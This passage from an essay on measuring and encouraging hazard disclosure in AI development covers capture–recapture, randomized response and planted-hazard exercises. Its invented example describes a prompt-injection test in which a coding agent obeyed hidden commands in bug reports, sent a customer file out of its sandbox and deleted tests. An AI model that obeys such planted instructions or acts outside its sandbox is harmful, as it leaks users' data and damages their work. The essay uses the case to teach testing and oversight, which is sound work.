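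Software can do much of this sorting, but it will make mistakes, so people should also read a random sample of what it puts aside. Suppose it marks 18,000 of the 20,000 incidents as minor and reviewers check 300 of those. If three turn out to be serious, the best estimate is that 1 percent of the 18,000, or about 180 incidents, are serious. With so few found, the real number could be from about 40 to 500. Even if the reviewers found none, there could be as many as 180.

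More careful sorting means more false alarms, and each pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts delays somebody's work. If nine pauses in ten turn out to be unnecessary, staff will be tempted to label alerts as less severe to avoid the rule. Somebody outside the project should therefore check a sample of the downgraded alerts too.

### An invented response record

The team, events and figures in this example are invented. After its premortem, the coding-agent team planned to hide commands in fifty bug reports and count how often the agent obeyed them. A careless team might respond to a bad result with "Risk noted. We will monitor after launch." Nobody could tell from that who made the decision or what would reverse it. This record is more useful:

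| Item | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Stopping condition, set on September 1 | We won't release if the agent obeys any hidden command that sends data out of the sandbox. |
| Hazard finding, September 9 | The agent obeyed 4 of 50 hidden commands. In one case it sent a test customer's settings file to an outside address. The security engineer reported this by name. |
| Who must answer | The head of engineering, who didn't set the launch date, by noon on September 11. Without an answer, the release stops. |
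| Answer, September 11 | I accept the finding. The release moves from September 22 to October 6 at the earliest. The infrastructure engineer will block the sandbox's outside connections by September 18. |
| Option rejected | Releasing on time with a warning to customers. The file left the sandbox before a customer had anything to approve. |
| Independent check | An engineer from the payments product, with no bonus tied to this release, will write 300 new hidden commands and run them by October 2. |
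| Disagreement | The product lead thinks the risk is small and a two-week delay will lose us a customer. The security engineer puts the chance of a data leak within six months at 15 percent even after the fix. |
| Cost | Two weeks' delay, about nine days of engineering work and possibly one customer. |
| When to reopen | Whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission. |

The reviewer uses 300 commands rather than 50 because an agent that obeys 6 percent of hidden commands would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of obeying none of the 50. The commands are new so that the team can't pass by blocking the old ones.

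Suppose that on October 2 the agent obeys two of the 300 commands, and both times it deletes a test without sending any data out. The stopping condition doesn't apply because it covers only data leaks, so the product lead could cite its wording and ask to release on October 6. But a deleted test could hide a bug that destroys a customer's records, so the reviewer enters a new hazard finding, and the head of engineering has until noon on October 5 to answer it.

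## Measuring whether hidden hazards are coming out

A company that opens a reporting channel or starts holding premortems will want to know whether engineers now disclose hazards they used to keep to themselves. It can't tell from the number of reports alone, because that number also rises when there are more hazards to report.

Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in a 1996 hospital study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes. She expected better-led units to make fewer medication errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff thought more highly of the nurse manager's coaching had higher error rates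 (correlation 0.74).

A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described being made to feel "on trial" by the manager.

Edmondson also separated the errors by how they were discovered. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with good coaching at 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. This suggests that good managers mainly changed what people reported. But eight units are too few to be sure that the two correlations really differ, and Edmondson concedes that the study can't distinguish errors made from errors detected.

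An AI company has the same difficulty unless it can compare its reports with evidence that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. Three measures can help, each covering a different part of the problem.

### Estimating how many hazards nobody has listed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and trapping again. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. Software engineers use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. To apply it to hazards, two groups list what could go wrong with a system, without talking to each other, and someone outside both groups identifies the hazards that appear on both lists.

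> Estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) ÷ hazards on both lists

Suppose one group lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the hazards the first group missed, its 15 hazards are half of the total, so the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, which leaves about five that nobody listed.

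The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, gives 29.5, and the plausible range is 25 to about 36. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated thousands of two-person inspections of a document with 30 defects, and this corrected version did best of the six they tried. It led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from actual inspections, reports that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low.

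Estimates come out too low mainly because people tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose a system has 15 obvious hazards, which each group has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones, which each group has a 10 percent chance of finding. Two groups will typically list 16 or 17 hazards each, with about 12 on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 22, when the true number is 45.

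Groups that work separately can still miss the same hazards. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They found that different people sometimes made the same mistake, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) recounts. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute had two equally expert teams analyse the same industrial unit with guide words. Their findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. A capture–recapture estimate based on these results would be that the two teams together had missed almost nothing. That may be true, or people with the same training may have overlooked the same accident.

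An estimate of how many hazards a premortem missed can be badly wrong, as the invented coding-agent team shows. Eight people wrote down six different hazards in its premortem. Only one person mentioned one of these hazards, and two people mentioned another. Ecologists use a formula called Chao's lower bound for such data, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) lists it among the ways of estimating unseen species. The formula squares the number of hazards that one person mentioned and divides by twice the number that two people mentioned. This gives 1 ÷ 2, so the team would expect to have missed half a hazard. When the team went through the guide words, it found two more hazards, the late edit and the shortened test run.

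Choosing groups with different backgrounds, such as engineers and customer support staff, reduces shared blind spots. But if the groups look in completely different places, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will also be too high if the person comparing the lists doesn't notice when two entries describe the same hazard. For example, one group may write "live password in the sandbox" and the other "agent can delete customer records". Missing three such matches out of ten raises the estimated total from 30 to 43.

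The number of missing hazards is also a poor measure of how much harm they could do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. To estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new defect, they recommend dividing the number of defects that exactly one user reported by the total number of reports. If 6 of 200 reports describe a defect that nobody else reported, that chance is about 3 percent.

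Despite the paper's title, this estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 reports was too low in almost half the runs. The problem gets worse if a developer keeps checking the estimate and stops testing when it looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, and tests it on records of real coding-agent sessions.

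These formulas suit test runs and crash logs better than a reporting channel. An engineer who sees that a colleague has already reported a hazard usually won't report it again, so too many hazards will have only one report. Neither capture–recapture nor the newer methods can distinguish a hazard that someone is hiding from one that nobody has thought of. If the infrastructure engineer leaves the password off the list on purpose, the list looks the same as if they had forgotten it.

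### Asking how many engineers are keeping quiet

To find out how much people are withholding, a company could ask them, "Do you know of a serious hazard that isn't in the risk register?" But anyone with a reason to hide a hazard also has a reason to answer no. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a way to ask such questions without learning anybody's answer.

Each engineer spins a spinner that nobody else can see. With probability *p*, say 70 percent, it lands on "I know of a serious unrecorded hazard." Otherwise it lands on "I don't know of one." The engineer says only "yes" if the statement is true of them, or "no" if it isn't. The interviewer never learns which statement the answer refers to, but can still work out the share of the whole group that knows of a hazard:

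> Share = (yes rate + *p* − 1) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

Suppose 200 engineers take part and 38 percent say yes. The share who know of a serious hazard that nobody has recorded is (0.38 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (1.4 − 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 20 percent. That is about 40 engineers, though they might all be thinking of the same hazard.

This protects engineers only partly. Before the survey, a manager who knew the overall share would give any engineer a 20 percent chance of knowing something. If that engineer says yes, the chance rises to 37 percent. Setting *p* closer to 50 percent protects people better, but at exactly 50 percent the answers carry no information.

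The spinner also makes the result much less precise. The standard error is almost 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 37 percent. A direct question that everybody answered truthfully would have a standard error of about 3 points. The company would need more than 1,800 engineers to match that with a spinner. With these numbers, the spinner gives a smaller error on average than a direct question only if fewer than about six in ten of the people who know of a hazard would admit it when asked directly.

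Tracking a company's progress is even harder. If the true share fell from 20 percent to zero in a year, the change between two surveys of 200 people would often not be statistically significant.

All this assumes people follow the spinner honestly, and often they don't. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), checked answers against what people had done. They recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games with a $2 prize, then asked them whether they had cheated, either directly or with one of three later variants of Warner's method. In a game where nobody could catch an individual cheat, only 10 percent of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. One variant, the crosswise model, raised this to almost 30 percent, but it also made about 11 percent of the honest players look like cheats. Overall, none of the variants did better than the direct question.

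Innocent people may worry that a "yes" will look like a confession. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which this worry could push estimates below those from direct questions, and even below zero. In the engineers' survey, a yes rate of 24 percent would give a share of −15 percent, which would show that something had gone wrong.

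Other results are more favourable. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim) reports a laboratory experiment in which people told the truth more often with randomization than without. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) found that this variant gave estimates about 5 points higher than direct questions, and that the difference was more likely among highly educated people, which would include most AI engineers. But Höglinger and Jann's honest players show that a higher estimate isn't always more accurate. A company can test for this by adding a question to which almost nobody should answer yes. *Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques* suggests asking whether people have ever received a donated organ. If the method estimates that 10 percent of the engineers have, its estimate for hazards is probably too high as well.

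For most AI companies, the better choice is an anonymous direct question in a survey run by an outside firm. The spinner is worth trying if a company has many hundreds of engineers and good reason to think most of them would lie. Neither version will pick up engineers who have seen the hazard and sincerely decided it isn't serious.

### Planting hazards and counting the reports

The dice games worked as a test because the researchers knew the truth. A company can arrange something similar by planting known hazards in a test project and seeing which ones people report. It can then also estimate how many real hazards the project has:

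> Estimated real hazards = real hazards reported × hazards planted ÷ planted hazards reported

Suppose somebody plants 20 hazards, and the team reports 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If the team reports real hazards at the same rate as planted ones, the project has 12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30 real hazards, and 18 are still unreported. With only 20 planted hazards, the number of real hazards could easily be from about 19 to 63.

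Planted hazards are more useful for finding out where reports get lost. After the exercise, someone from outside the team can show each participant the list in private and ask which hazards they saw, what they made of them and whom they told. An invented result might look like this:

| Stage | Hazards remaining, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Somebody noticed it | 16 |
| Somebody who noticed it thought it was serious | 9 |
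| Somebody reported it | 8 |
| The team fixed it or held the release | 5 |

This team loses seven hazards because people decide they don't matter and only one because nobody speaks up, so an anonymous channel would recover one at most. Listing the weaknesses in their own case would be a better exercise. The answers are only roughly reliable, because some people will claim to have seen a hazard they missed, and others will say they thought a hazard was harmless when they were actually afraid to mention it. The project's logs can at least show who opened the file.

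The method involves deceiving employees, so a company should tell them beforehand that it will plant hazards in some test projects during the year, without saying which ones. Nobody should plant one in a system that customers use. Someone outside the team should list every planted hazard and confirm afterwards that all of them are gone. Only the people running the exercise should see individuals' results, because an engineer who loses a promotion for missing a planted hazard will have little reason to report a real one.

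Announcing the exercise may also lead an engineer who finds a copied password to assume it's another test and leave it for somebody else. The company can reduce this risk by promising to answer within an hour if anyone asks whether a hazard is real, and by thanking people equally for reporting real hazards and test ones.

A planted flaw is also easier to report than a real one because it is nobody's fault. In the invented premortem, the password was awkward to bring up because the infrastructure engineer had put it there. An experimenter could come closer to that situation by leading participants to make the mistake themselves, for instance by giving them a script with the wrong default setting. This would test candour better but deceive participants more harshly, so volunteers should know beforehand that the study involves some deception.

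### A trial of the methods

No study has yet compared how well these methods get AI developers to report hazards they know about. The premortem experiments mostly measured confidence and the number of reasons people gave. A proper trial would randomly assign whole teams to either a premortem or an ordinary risk meeting of the same length, so that extra thinking time couldn't explain the result.

Each participant would come across two planted hazards during the work. One would be an ambiguous test result that is easy to dismiss, in a project the participant wants to succeed. The other would be plainly serious but awkward to report, because a senior colleague caused it and fixing it would cost the team a bonus. The first hazard tests whether a method can overcome motivated reasoning, and the second tests whether it can overcome organizational pressure. If the two obstacles are as different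 as they seem, a premortem should help more with the first and a confidential channel more with the second.

The researchers would count a hazard as reported only if someone with the power to act received a specific account of it before the deadline. Judges would read the reports in a common format, without knowing which method a team had used. The researchers should publish these rules before collecting data, because otherwise they could choose whichever definition of a report favours their method.

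Suppose 40 percent of people report the awkward hazard after an ordinary meeting, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60 percent. The usual calculation is:

> People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. But members of a team influence one another, as in the torpedo experiment. If the correlation within teams of eight is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, which brings it to about 160 people, or 20 teams, per group.

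Two groups would therefore take about 40 teams and 320 people. That is a lot, but Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study that surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at errors six months later. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 40 to 50 percent, would take about 80 teams in each group.

The researchers should also track incidents in the teams' real projects, because the methods are meant to reduce them. They shouldn't expect a clear answer soon. If one team in 20 has a serious incident each year, a group of 20 teams will have about one a year, and the difference between one incident and none could easily be luck.

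### What one company can do by itself

Few companies have 40 similar teams, and in those that do, the teams talk to one another. A company can still introduce a method in stages and choose at random which teams start first. The teams still waiting serve as a comparison for a few months. This is better than starting with volunteers, who were probably already more open.

A company can also audit a few randomly chosen projects every quarter. An engineer from elsewhere in the company lists each project's serious hazards without seeing the team's risk register, and a second person checks how many were already in it. US health inspectors used a similar method when they compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' records. If the register contained 9 of the auditor's 30 hazards in the first year and 18 of 30 in the second, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase. The auditor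 will also miss some hazards, so the percentage is more useful for comparing years than for measuring everything the team knows.

After an incident, the company can ask in confidence who had seen a sign of the problem beforehand and whether they had told anyone. Over a year or two, it can track the share of incidents in which someone saw a sign and didn't report it. Most companies will have too few serious incidents for a reliable percentage, but even three answers can show whether people kept quiet out of fear or because the sign seemed trivial.

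### What happens when a bonus depends on the number

Any of these measures can stop working once somebody's pay depends on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. If executives had rewarded the hospital units with the fewest recorded errors in Edmondson's study, they would probably have rewarded units where staff were afraid to report errors. Rewarding the units with the most recorded errors would not have worked for long either, because staff can split one mistake into three reports or send in trivial ones.

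*STAR* (2024) explains that people who attack language models to find their flaws also tend to gravitate towards familiar or easily exploitable weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identifiable harms can make this worse. A target of 50 hazard findings a quarter may therefore produce many versions of the same finding.

More sophisticated measures can fail in ways that are harder to notice. In the capture–recapture example, the two groups had 10 hazards in common, and the formula estimated that five more had not been found. If the groups compare notes beforehand and have 14 in common, they will list 21 different hazards, and the estimated total will be 21.4. The team has found fewer hazards but appears to have found them all. With planted hazards, a team can learn to recognize the style of whoever plants them. A manager can skew a survey just by mentioning that last year's result was disappointing.

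Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the hazard-reporting figures should collect them. Managers can use their own team's figures to decide what to change, but the company shouldn't rank teams by them or put them in a bonus formula. The board can still hold people responsible by looking at individual cases, such as a manager who received a confirmed hazard finding and let the deadline pass.
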